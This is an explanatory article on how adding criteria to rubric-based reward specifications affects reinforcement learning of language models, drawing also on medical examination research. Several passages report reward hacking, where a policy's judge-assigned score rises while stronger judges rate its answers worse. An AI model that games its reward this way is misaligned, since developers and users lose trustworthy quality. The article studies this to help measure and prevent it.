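# What adding more criteria to a reward specification buys in practice

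## What a reward specification is and what it means to add to it

A large language model first learns to predict text, and later training stages shape how it answers. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In arithmetic, a program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known result. Medical advice has no such answer key, so developers write criteria for what a good answer should contain and have a second language model grade answers against them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found signs of this practice in the technical reports on four Chinese production models: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

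A reward specification is everything that determines the reward: the criteria, their weights, the judge (the language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion) and the rule that turns the verdicts into one number. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the criteria and small checking programs prepared before training starts. The wider sense suits anyone who wants to change the outcome, because a new judge can alter the rewards even if the criteria's wording stays the same. Adding a criterion is a simpler change that may take only a sentence or a line of code, but it is much harder to find out whether it improved the answers or only the score.

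### The training loop

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts. A stronger model had written a rubric for each prompt, a list of 7.5 items on average. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored them against the rubric. An algorithm then adjusted the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeated with the next prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same loop, with the same judge and 16 answers per prompt.

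In one version of the method the judge decides on each item separately, and the reward is a normalized weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *k* is the number of items, *w* is the weight of an item, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

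In an invented example, a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord who has kept their deposit. The rubric has four items, weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the policy writes four letters.

| Rubric item (weight) | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C | Letter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the deposit back and states the amount (5) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sets a date for payment (3) | no | no | yes | yes |
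| Gives the address of the flat (1) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stays polite (1) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Letter C asks for the money but leaves out the amount. It still ties with B because meeting the three lighter items makes up for missing the heaviest one, an effect called compensation.

The rewards do not act on the policy directly. Both experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

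$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four letters have a mean reward of 0.5, so they deviate from it by -0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation, about 0.212. Dividing each deviation by it gives advantages of about -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes letters like D more likely and letters like A less likely, and B and C contribute nothing to the update. When the reward comes only at the end, every word-piece of an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces D's rudeness as much as its payment date.

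If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, this formula gives each one an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It also notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. The other common convention divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which would give the outer letters advantages of -1.22 and 1.22.

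The division also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 yield the same advantages as the letters above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect for questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. In a rubric, once every letter meets the heavy items, a politeness item of weight 1 can determine the whole update for that prompt. A low weight therefore protects less against a bad criterion than it seems to. Weng and colleagues switched the division off in their training runs.

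### Three forms of criterion

A rubric item applies to one prompt. One of the medical prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. An item with a weight of 5 therefore requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over those four hours, a requirement that would be useless or wrong for any other patient.

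A principle is meant to apply to all prompts, and a set of principles is called a constitution. In the best-known early case, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they drew one principle at random and asked a language model which of two answers was better by that principle. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They combined the model's choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train another model, which supplied the reward. Each principle therefore affects the reward only indirectly, and a seventeenth would be used in about one comparison in seventeen.

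A reward term is a number added to the reward, often by a program with no judge involved. The Chinese company DeepSeek added one because its reasoning model mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this term as a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The developers knew that it slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people found the output easier to read.

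The forms overlap. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same list of generic items, such as a requirement to be concise, for every prompt. These items were effectively principles, and they did worse than items written for the prompt. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, differing in how much the criteria depend on the prompt.

### Four kinds of addition

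Adding a criterion can mean covering a new requirement, splitting a broad criterion into narrower ones, restating a criterion already on the list, or adding a penalty. The table shows each change applied separately to the invented letters. Its last row shows a new item that all four letters happen to meet.

| Change to the rubric | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Average | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
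| None | 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | -1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| New requirement, weight 2, met by B only | 0.17, 0.58, 0.42, 0.67 | 0.46 | -1.53, 0.65, -0.22, 1.09 |
| Heaviest item split into two of 2.5 each | 0.20, 0.50, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.56 | -1.52, -0.26, 0.79, 1.00 |
| Payment date restated, weight 3 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.62, 0.85 | 0.50 | -1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Penalty, weight -2, incurred by D only | 0.33, 0.58, 0.58, 0.67 | 0.54 | -1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1.00 |
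| New item, weight 2, met by all | 0.33, 0.58, 0.58, 0.83 | 0.58 | -1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

Suppose the new requirement is that the letter should give the date the tenancy ended. Only B gives it, so B now beats C. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which has a language model revise rubrics, instructs it that a new criterion must be able to fail while the current ones pass. People often discover such requirements only by looking at actual answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives examples of criteria that its method added to rubrics during training. One is that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which guards against answers that pile up details to collect points.

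Splitting a criterion keeps the requirements the same but changes which answers get credit. In the example, the heaviest item requires a letter both to ask for the deposit and to state the amount. When these are separate criteria, letter C earns half of the five points and overtakes B. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, automated splitting. They collected eight sample answers per prompt and had a language model break up any criterion that more than two of the answers met, reasoning that a criterion many answers meet does little to distinguish them.

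Adding an item that restates an existing one gives the repeated criterion more weight. If a second item requires the letter to "tell the landlord when to pay", the payment date counts for six points and the amount for five. Training then favours letter C, which omits the amount, and discourages letter B, which states it, although nobody decided that the date matters more than the amount. Shen and colleagues compare this mistake to a physician treating two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence.

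A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a formula that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. An answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of the penalty's weight, and the total is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. In the example, letter D loses part of its lead because it cites a clause that the lease does not contain. Useful penalties are hard to write in advance. On a medical test of 1,000 prompts, Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% whether or not the training rubrics included "pitfall" items about likely errors. They suggest that the language model writing those items could not predict the mistakes the policy would make.

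Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways a rubric can fail, including missing criteria, bundled criteria and redundancy. Covering a new requirement or splitting a broad criterion can therefore fix a known fault, while restating a criterion introduces one. All three changes make the rubric longer, so its length doesn't show which one was made.

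### Why a higher score is weak evidence

The proxy score is the score that training optimizes. In the table, its movements have little to do with how useful each change to the specification is. Adding the item that all four letters meet raises the average from 0.50 to 0.58 but leaves every advantage the same, because GRPO cancels whatever the whole group shares. The new requirement lowers the average, though it is the only change that adds something the tenant might need and the old list lacked. Scores under two different specifications are not on the same scale.

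A score that rises during training under a fixed specification does not show that a criterion is useful either. Training raises whatever it rewards, so the score on a pointless criterion will usually rise too. Some of the gain may come from answers that the judge wrongly credits, and some may come while qualities that no criterion covers get worse. Either way the result is reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while the intended quality falls or stands still. In one of Yang and colleagues' medical runs, the training judge's score on new prompts rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

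Held-out quality is quality measured by criteria or judgements that training did not use. To learn whether a criterion helped, a developer would train two policies that differ only in that criterion and compare their held-out quality on new prompts. The choice of measure determines which failures can be detected. A stronger judge from another company, applying the same rubric, can reveal where credit was given wrongly, but not problems the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore added judges who compared whole answers without seeing a rubric. In their setting, these judges preferred the policy from before training, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained one. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, offers an independent list of criteria, but that list can also omit things. For the landlord letters, a housing adviser could read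 pairs of letters without the rubric and pick the one to send.

These measures also have errors. Yang and colleagues call their stronger judge the best available estimate of quality, not the truth. They decline to interpret the size of the gap between the two judges and look instead at whether the judges' scores move in the same direction. A judge that is too strict by a constant amount shifts its whole score curve down, but this can't make the curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. A judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce that pattern, so they also examined which criteria the training judge had credited wrongly.

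## Estimating what one more criterion can add

Training one policy with a criterion and one without it shows whether the criterion helped, but this takes two training runs. A developer can make a rougher estimate beforehand by checking for three possible gains. A new criterion can cover a requirement that the reward specification leaves out, help to average out the judge's errors, or separate answers that would otherwise earn the same reward. For the landlord letters, an item on the date the tenancy ended would cover a missing requirement, and a second, independent check of the amount would help to average out judging errors. If every letter already sets a payment date, an item on whether that date is realistic would separate letters that would otherwise earn the same reward.

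### Covering what the specification omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a machine whose reward includes only *J* of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's reward rises with every attribute it includes, and the machine maximizes that reward.

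Their first theorem states that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free resources, and spending them on a listed attribute would raise the reward, so the process would not yet have settled.

That outcome need not be bad, since the sacrifice might be worth it. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is bad: for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing an incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for *any* incomplete list, so adding a criterion does not remove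 the guarantee of harm if the list still leaves something out.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being), and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing a reward that includes one, two, three or all four attributes leads to a total utility of 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20, respectively. Each added attribute increases utility, but by a little less than the one before.

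Whether a two-item reward helps also depends on where the system starts and how long it trains. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. Rewarding only revenue and engagement quality first raises the total to a peak of 20, with all four attributes at 5. Further training drives diversity and well-being to zero, and the total drops to 14.1, below where it started.

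Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe when the guarantee of harm fails. If the machine must hold omitted attributes at their starting values, every gain in reward is a real gain. A second remedy is to keep changing the list. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

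Here *U* is utility, *C* measures the use of resources and *s* is the level of the attribute. If the reward includes the most sensitive attributes and the machine wastes no resources, small increases in reward also increase utility. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2*s*), so it rises as the level falls. Revenue and engagement quality therefore belong in the reward at the start, and diversity and well-being do once they have fallen below the other two. The criterion most worth adding is the one the current policy neglects most, and a developer can find it only by reading the policy's current answers.

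Rubrics don't fully match the theorem's assumptions. A rubric item is usually either met or not met, so a letter that already meets every item gains nothing by sacrificing more politeness. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, often with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Many qualities of an answer hardly compete. Stating the amount, for example, doesn't make a letter rude. Qualities compete mainly when space is short or when the easiest way to meet an item damages something else. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the pressure on omitted qualities but not its size. It applies most directly to reward terms that can grow without limit.

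A list of criteria can itself reduce coverage. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a "criteria gap bias", in which telling judges what to look for also permits them to ignore everything else. A judge asked only which letter is better may notice rudeness that the same judge might miss when working through a list with no item about it. Part of what a new item adds can therefore be coverage that the list had removed.

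### Averaging out the judge's errors

Psychologists have long had a formula for the benefit of lengthening a test, the Spearman–Brown formula. If items correlate with one another by ρ on average, the reliability of a score built from *m* of them is

$$R_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Reliability here means how closely the score would match a score from another set of similar items. At ρ = 0.3, reliability is 0.30 for one item, 0.68 for five, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five language-model judges and notes its main assumption, that added judges are exchangeable with the existing ones. For criteria, this means that a new item is as good as the old ones and overlaps with them to the same degree.

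A reliable score can still be wrong. If a judge favours long answers on every item, the item scores correlate more strongly and reliability rises. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam. Nine of the models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring, yet the models' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's error was larger than the typical disagreement between two trained human raters. GRPO cancels a judge's overall severity, but not errors that favour one answer over another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers on each checklist line, which requires trusted labels.

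Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the error itself. Take two answers, and let *Y* be +1 if the first is better and -1 if the second is. Criterion *k* gives a verdict that equals *μₖY* on average, where *μₖ* is its edge. A criterion that picks the better answer 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time has an edge of 0.2. The rest of the verdict is noise, *Zₖ*. With weights *w*, the total is

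$$\sum_k w_k \hat{Y}_k = Y\,(w^\top \mu) + w^\top Z$$

The total favours the wrong answer only if the noise points the wrong way and is at least as large as the combined edge, *w*ᵀ*μ*. Shen and colleagues assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The chance that such noise exceeds a value *a* in one direction is at most exp(-*a*²/2*V*), where *V* is its variance. Here *V* is *w*ᵀΣ*w*, and Σ records the variance of each criterion's noise and how the noises vary together. Substituting the combined edge for *a* gives

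$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

A larger ratio means a lower bound on the error. If all *m* criteria have equal weights, the same edge *μ*, the same variance *σ*² and the same correlation ρ between their errors, the top of the ratio is *m*²*μ*² and the bottom is *σ*²[*m* + *m*(*m*-1)ρ]. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

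The second factor also appears in the Spearman–Brown formula, where ρ measures agreement between items, and more agreement makes the score more reliable. In the error bound, ρ instead measures how correlated the criteria's errors are, so a higher ρ makes extra criteria less useful. The table shows how many independent criteria a list is equivalent to at different correlations.

| Number of criteria | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.16 | ρ = 0.3 |
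|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.05 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 4.10 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 4.95 | 2.99 |
| 40 | 40.00 | 5.52 | 3.15 |
| Upper limit | none | 6.25 | 3.33 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from five criteria to forty adds less than going from one to five.

Correlations of this size are realistic. In Sunkavalli's study, when a model gave five sub-scores in a single call, they correlated by 0.26 on average beyond what essay quality explained. In a follow-up with six cheaper models, scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. If those figures carried over to rubric verdicts, five criteria judged separately would be worth slightly more than twenty judged together. They are only a rough guide, because Sunkavalli also found that such correlations depend heavily on how the scores are calibrated.

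The same limit applies to adding judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, doubling the number to twenty raised this only from 1.116 to 1.123. A new criterion may add more than a repeated question because it can direct the judge to different evidence in the answer.

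### When another criterion makes the total worse

The bound assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. Without that assumption, adding a criterion can do harm. Five uncorrelated criteria with equal weights, each with an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1, have a combined edge of 1 and a combined variance of 5, so the ratio is 0.20. A sixth criterion always adds to the variance but may not add to the edge, in which case the ratio falls.

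| Sixth criterion | Ratio | Approximate chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 33% |
| Edge 0.2 | 0.240 | 31% |
| Edge 0 | 0.167 | 34% |
| Edge -0.2 | 0.107 | 37% |

The last column assumes the noise is normally distributed. The bound is far looser and allows an error rate of up to 90% at a ratio of 0.20, even though a coin toss would be wrong only 50% of the time. The bound is useful for comparing lists but not for predicting how often a given list will be wrong.

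A criterion with a weak positive edge may still not help. In this example, the sixth criterion needs an edge of at least 0.095, about half the average of the others, to break even. If all the errors correlate by 0.3, the minimum rises to 0.168. With twenty existing criteria and the same correlation, it is 0.19, almost the average edge of the list. Adding a criterion to a long list with correlated errors therefore helps only if the new criterion is about as good as the existing ones or makes different errors.

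These losses come from giving the new criterion full weight. Someone who knew every edge and correlation could give a useless criterion zero weight and lose nothing. But estimating an edge takes data, and with 100 pairs of answers that people have compared, the standard error is about 0.1. That is small enough to distinguish an edge of 0.2 from zero, but not from 0.1.

### Giving training differences to learn from

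*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward varies little across a policy's answers, training by policy gradient (the family of methods that includes GRPO) improves true quality only slowly, even if the reward is accurate. A less accurate reward that varies more can therefore lead to faster improvement. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this cannot help when all the answers receive the same reward.

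Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a tie. If each of *G* answers independently meets a criterion with probability *p*, all of them get the same verdict with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight answers and *p* = 0.9, the chance that one criterion fails to separate the answers is 43%. Bay and Yearick calculated a similar share, 44%, for groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems marked right or wrong. If a rubric has several independent criteria, each with *p* = 0.9, the chance that none of them separates the answers is 0.43 raised to the power of the number of criteria. That is 19% with two criteria, 8% with three, 3.4% with four and 1.5% with five.

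How hard the criteria are to meet matters more than how many there are. A single criterion that each answer meets with probability 0.5 fails to separate eight answers only 0.8% of the time, which is less often than five criteria at 0.9. Bay and Yearick show that when a criterion alone determines the reward, the update is also largest if half the answers meet it. A developer can test a proposed criterion with little compute by sampling eight answers to each of a hundred prompts and counting how often some of the eight meet it and others don't.

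Real rubrics fall far short of what the calculation for independent criteria predicts. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, alternately to write answers and to write rubrics. They tested it on 100 fixed prompts at five points during training, and in 27% to 44% of the groups, every answer received the same reward. Their judge gave one score for the whole rubric, which may have hidden some differences. In 16% to 28% of the rubrics, meeting one criterion largely implied meeting another.

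Easy prompts can produce the same result without any overlap in wording. Suppose every answer meets all five criteria on 80% of prompts, and each answer meets each criterion half the time on the other 20%. The average rate is still 0.9, but about 80% of the groups have identical rewards. A sixth criterion that is easy on the same prompts would barely change that share.

The benefit also fades as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026), a study of training models to write scripts, found that the initial criteria, one after another, came to give full credit to all eight sampled answers. It then compared training with a fixed rubric and a revised one from the same checkpoints. After five more steps, models trained with the revised rubric scored an average of 0.12 points higher on fixed measures of quality, and after 20 steps the gap was 0.79 points.

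A new criterion can break ties between answers without helping the policy learn anything useful. Suppose a developer adds a criterion that the judge decides by a coin toss. The share of tied groups would fall from 43% to 0.3%, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny weight on the criterion would produce full-size updates in random directions from the groups that had tied. *EvoRubric* (2026) describes a method that removes criteria once all answers meet them, but it also checks each criterion for errors and unsupported requirements, since a criterion can separate answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

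### How much the weights matter

A new criterion also needs a weight, and the calculations above suggest that a bad weight could spoil the gain. Evidence from psychology is reassuring, at least for fixed sets of cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of combining several measurements into one prediction. The table gives the correlations between prediction and outcome for three of its examples.

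| What was predicted | Human judges | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Fitted weights come from past cases, and small samples make them unstable. Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 cases per measurement to beat equal weights on new cases. Fitted weights did clearly better than equal weights in the psychiatric example, which had 861 patients and 11 measurements, but worse in the Illinois example, which had 90 students and 10 measurements. A rubric written for a single prompt usually has no past cases to fit weights to.

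Equal weights lose little because quite different weightings rank cases similarly. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and vary equally, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that small changes to the best weights hardly change the result. The finding holds only if each measurement points in the right direction (a positive edge), the measurements are on a common scale, and no two of them correlate negatively.

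Training can break the last condition. In one of Dawes's examples, the Denver police were choosing a bullet, and all but eight of the candidates were worse than some other candidate on both stopping power and risk of harm. Any positive weighting would have picked one of those eight. The police were choosing from a fixed set, but a policy can produce new answers that score higher on one criterion and lower on another. Among such answers, the two criteria correlate negatively.

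The loss from a wrong weight then depends on how the qualities trade off. Suppose the true value of an answer is *X* + 2*Y*, but the reward is 2*X* + *Y*. If the two qualities compete for a fixed number of words, so that *X* + *Y* cannot exceed 10, the policy puts everything into *X* and achieves a true value of 10 out of a possible 20. If returns diminish, so that *X*² + *Y*² cannot exceed 100, the policy achieves 80% of the possible value, or 95% if the reward weights the qualities equally. The flat maximum therefore persists under optimization when each quality becomes harder to increase the more of it an answer has, but not when the policy can exchange one quality for another at a constant rate.

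The training results of Shen and colleagues offer a limited test of equal weights on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Their two policies scored 81.3% and 68.6% with equal weights, 80.6% and 68.0% with weights chosen by a language model, and 82.8% and 71.1% with weights that corrected for overlap between criteria. Equal weights did at least as well as the language model's weights, but correcting for overlap added 1.5 to 2.5 points over equal weights. None of the weights were fitted to human judgements, and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Longer training with a weaker penalty would give the policy more room to exploit a wrong weight.

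## Choosing between a detailed list and an overall judgement: evidence from medical examinations

A developer can ask the judge how good the whole answer is instead of writing another criterion. Medical schools have faced a similar choice since the 1970s, when they began to use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through timed stations and perform one task at each, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner scores them. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) describes a final examination at a Rwandan medical school, where students spent 12 minutes at each of 15 stations.

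Examiners score a station in two main ways. A binary checklist names specific actions, and the examiner marks each one as done or not done. On a global rating scale, the examiner judges how well the candidate performed, either overall or on a few broad dimensions. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues studied a Dutch course that used both. Its checklist included recognizing a blocked airway and supplying oxygen, while examiners used its global scale to give a mark out of ten for independent functioning in an emergency department. A station's checklist resembles a rubric written for one prompt, and a global rating resembles a judge's single score for an answer.

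### Why experts can lose points

In 1996, 53 surgical residents (doctors training as surgeons) performed simulated operations at eight stations, each watched by two surgeons. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales* (Regehr et al., 1998) reports how consistently each method ranked the residents across stations. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, checklists scored 0.79, global ratings given after a checklist 0.89, and global ratings alone 0.85. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%.

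By comparing ratings with those of the surgeon who had no checklist, Regehr and colleagues could also test whether working through a checklist first improves the global rating. They concluded that it improved neither the reliability nor the validity of that rating.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, found that checklist scores could fall as skill rose. At two psychiatry stations, practising family physicians received higher global ratings but lower checklist scores than both residents and medical students.

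The usual explanation is that experts skip steps. The physician Ahmed Mahmoud (2023) writes in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* that novices collect a lot of information and then look for a diagnosis in it, while experienced doctors concentrate on the central problem and leave out less relevant steps. A checklist therefore awards points for thoroughness that it does not award for skill.

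In an invented example, a checklist has 20 items, and only six of them help to tell the possible diagnoses apart.

| Candidate | Diagnostic items met (of 6) | Other items met (of 14) | Score on all 20 | Score on the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3 | 12 | 75% | 50% |
| Expert | 6 | 4 | 50% | 100% |

Here the weaker candidate meets more of the 14 other items than the expert does. Weights could put the expert ahead, but only if each diagnostic item counted more than 2.67 times as much as each of the others.

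Another remedy would be to add items for what experts do better. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for such things by filming 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians interviewing simulated patients. They classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary or another type. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians', but only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups. They recommended giving credit for summaries, empathy and information, but concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to capture by counting. Some missing qualities are therefore hard to turn into items even when examiners can recognize them.

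### Removing items that measure thoroughness

*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) is the closest thing to an experiment on the number of items. Teachers at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians then picked out the items that helped distinguish between competing diagnoses. The researchers scored the performances of 155 final-year students twice, once with the full lists and once with only the selected items.

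| Measure | Full lists | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors who filled in the lists (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an item separates stronger from weaker students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency of the items | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability of the total score | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The increase in internal consistency is surprising because removing half the items at random would lower a reliability of 0.80 to 0.67, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so these items add variation unrelated to clinical reasoning.

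The practical gain was smaller than that increase suggests. Generalizability, an estimate of how well the total score would carry over to other cases, rose by only 0.029. According to the same formula, adding a seventh case to the six-case examination would have raised it slightly more.

The study also can't separate the effect of fewer items from that of better ones, because it didn't compare the short lists with random selections of the same length. Both scores came from the same performances, so no one performed under the short lists. The study supports removing items that have no bearing on the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a short list is better in general.

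### When checklists do as well as ratings

The finding that checklists miss expertise became widely accepted, although it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. *Are rating scales really better than checklists* (Wood and Pugh, 2019) tested it on 27 stations from three annual examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one. At the three communication stations, neither measure distinguished residents by year of training.

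Wood and Pugh suggest that checklists have improved. Older ones tended to list everything a candidate might do, while theirs concentrated on the key features of each case. Homer, Fuller and colleagues describe the same shift in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, along with the grouping of small steps into larger items. Wood and Pugh's stations were also harder, testing skills expected of fourth-year residents, whereas the earlier psychiatry stations were designed for students. One weakness of their study is that the same examiner completed both forms, so each score may have influenced the other.

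*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies of simulated tasks with 1,819 trainees. In 39 of the studies, the same person used both instruments. The checklists averaged 19 items and the global scales six, and scores from the two correlated at 0.76. Agreement between raters was similar, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global scales. By Wood and Pugh's count of the review's results, seven studies favoured global scales, two favoured checklists and 25 found no difference.

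Global scales were more consistent across stations than checklists, at 0.80 against 0.69. But nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale throughout and a different checklist for each task, so raters' growing familiarity with the scale may have produced some of the advantage.

Two studies reached opposite results, which shows how much the findings depend on the details of each study. In the Dutch emergency course, 144 residents each handled one simulated emergency, and eight raters later scored videos of 22 of them. Dankbaar and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. It was 0.30 for whether critical actions were correct, 0.39 for whether they were timely and 0.50 for the global rating. The raters came from different specialties, and in later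 discussions they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant.

Easy items may also have made agreement between raters look poor. The videos came from two of the course's four scenarios, in which residents met an average of 92% and 96% of the checklist items in the live examination. When nearly everyone meets nearly every item, scores barely differ between candidates, so a few disagreements between raters can make agreement look poor. Such items would also give GRPO few differences to learn from.

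*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) found much higher agreement between examiners on a checklist than on a global rating. Forty-five physicians, divided equally among interns, cardiology residents and consultants, made ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart. When two experts scored ten of the examinations, their agreement was 0.95 on the checklist and 0.61 on the global rating. Both scores separated all three levels of experience, with correlations of 0.74 for the checklist and 0.76 for the global rating.

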